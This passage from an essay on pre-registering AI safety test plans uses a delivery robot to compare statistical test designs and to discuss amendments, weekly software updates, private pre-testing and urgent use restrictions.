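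The fixed order removes that need. Suppose the robot is good enough in dry weather but not in light or heavy rain. The maker can make a false claim only if the robot passes in light rain, which has at most a 5 percent chance. If it fails there, the test stops and the maker can't make a claim about heavy rain. The same reasoning works wherever the first inadequate condition falls in the order, so the chance of making any false claim is at most 5 percent.

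The maker can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which splits the 5 percent allowance for error equally among the three claims and raises the requirement to 817 clean runs for each. The maker can then judge the three kinds of weather in any order, and a failure in one does not affect the others.

The table compares the designs for a robot that fails in 0.1 percent of runs in all weather, one fifth of the rate the claim allows.

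| | Fixed order | Split allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs per claim | 598 | 817 |
| Runs for all three claims | 1,794 | 2,451 |
| Chance of at least one claim | 55% | 83% |
| Chance of all three claims | 17% | 9% |

The fixed order suits conditions that run from easy to hard, because a robot that fails in dry weather is unlikely to do better in a downpour. It also saves runs, since the maker can stop collecting data after a failure. Splitting is better when the conditions have no natural order, as with rain, darkness and steep hills, because in a fixed order one unlucky run on the first condition would block every claim.

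Both designs often reject a good robot because they allow no failures. The maker could instead register a test of 947 runs that allows one failure, which supports the same claim. The robot in the table would then pass in dry weather about three-quarters of the time, up from 55 percent. But the maker has to choose this rule in advance. It can't add 349 runs after seeing a failure in the first 598 and keep the same confidence.

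A maker that wants to test the widest domain first and fall back to a narrower one if the system fails has to split the 5 percent allowance across the three domains. Using the full allowance at each step would give the maker three chances at a lucky pass, and the risk of a false claim could reach 14 percent. Listing three domains is still worthwhile even with the allowance split, because it requires 817 clean runs, whereas the corrected bound would require about 1,980 if the maker could choose any combination of ten conditions after testing.

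These figures assume independent runs that represent real use. Sending the robot down one street 598 times would support a claim only about that street. For language models, the plan must also specify how many times to repeat each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that AI agents often succeed and fail at the same task under identical conditions, and that rewording an instruction can make them fail. Repeating a task measures how consistently an agent performs it, but a claim about a whole domain requires varied tasks and wordings.

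### Hazards that appear during testing

A developer can't register a hazard it hasn't discovered. The York researchers found the limits of their office robot's sensors only by testing them. A rule that froze the domain before that testing would have made the robot less safe.

But registration can come after this exploratory work and before the test that supports the public claim. Carro and colleagues answer the same complaint by saying that a registered plan does not forbid exploration or deviations, as long as the evaluators disclose and explain them.

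Some hazards will still appear during the final test. Suppose the robot's wheels jam in tram tracks, an unlisted hazard. The maker should file a dated amendment that excludes streets with trams and gives the reason. The failed run stays on the record, and the maker needs fresh runs to support its claim about the remaining streets. If the maker had excluded those streets before seeing any results, because the city had announced new tram works, it could have kept its original test plan. A registrar could ask for a reasonable justification in both cases, as financial auditors must when a client wants to change the terms of an audit.

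Dated amendments are useful even when they look suspicious. Because Lilly recorded its change to the Xigris trial's entry rules, the FDA's reviewers could check whether the change explained the better results, and they found that it did not.

The PRML project has disclosed changes to a target of its own. Its Manifund page originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for testing whether anyone wanted the software. In August the applicant moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, including a single paid contract. Because the page states both changes, donors can see that the new target is later and easier, and judge whether the timing of pending funding decisions justifies the changes.

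### Systems that change every week

Developers may update an AI system before they can finish testing it. At 100 runs a day, the robot's three tests would take at least 18 days, and by then a company that releases software weekly would be selling a version that nobody had tested.

This is mainly a problem with testing, because the results would go out of date with or without a registry. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. For the robot, a new map might leave the result valid, while a new braking program would invalidate it. The maker could register in advance which changes invalidate a result, along with one standing plan for all future versions, so it wouldn't have to write a new entry every week.

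A standing plan is weaker if the maker can keep resubmitting until a robot passes. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a 598-run test. If the maker submits essentially the same robot every week, the chance of at least one pass in a year is 93 percent. The registry should show the failed versions next to the one that passed, and a buyer should be wary of a pass that follows a dozen failures and a trivial update.

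Some tests are not worth registering separately. Carro and colleagues think their protocol poorly suits very urgent evaluations and routine ones with settled methods. They recommend it when other people will rely on the results as evidence, such as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. A company would therefore need to register the test behind a failure rate in its sales brochure, but not a weekly check for software bugs.

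### Private tests before registration

A developer can test in private, find out where its system fails and then register only the domain where it expects the system to pass. Vaccaro accepts that nobody can prevent this. The template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but filing a specific false statement is riskier than staying silent, particularly if someone could disprove it with a former employee's account or a leaked log.

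Private testing need not make the failure rate misleading. If the robot's maker excludes heavy rain from the domain after private runs, then carries out a single new test of 598 runs in dry weather on routes it did not choose, the test is fresh and the claim is sound. The rate becomes misleading if the maker has already practised on the same routes or repeats the whole test until it passes.

The bigger problem is that the public entry would not disclose the failures in heavy rain, so the sample entry includes a line for earlier tests. A registry that accepts whatever developers submit could not check that line, but an auditor with access to the company's records could.

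### Restrictions that cannot wait

Registration would be harmful if a developer had to keep a dangerous condition in its domain while it waited for approval or finished a test. Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them entered lanes under construction, and filing a plan first would not have made anyone safer.

The rules can treat restricting use differently from making a claim. A developer should be free to immediately stop using a system in any condition, and record the date, the reason and the failures afterwards. American rules already treat new safety warnings on approved medical devices roughly this way.

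Until a new test is complete, the developer can publish the original result for the wider domain and say which condition it has removed. If the robot's maker finds on Monday that heavy rain blinds the camera, it can bring the robots in that afternoon, file the change on Tuesday and begin 598 new dry runs on Wednesday. It can advertise a failure rate below 0.5 percent in dry weather only after it completes all of those runs without a failure.
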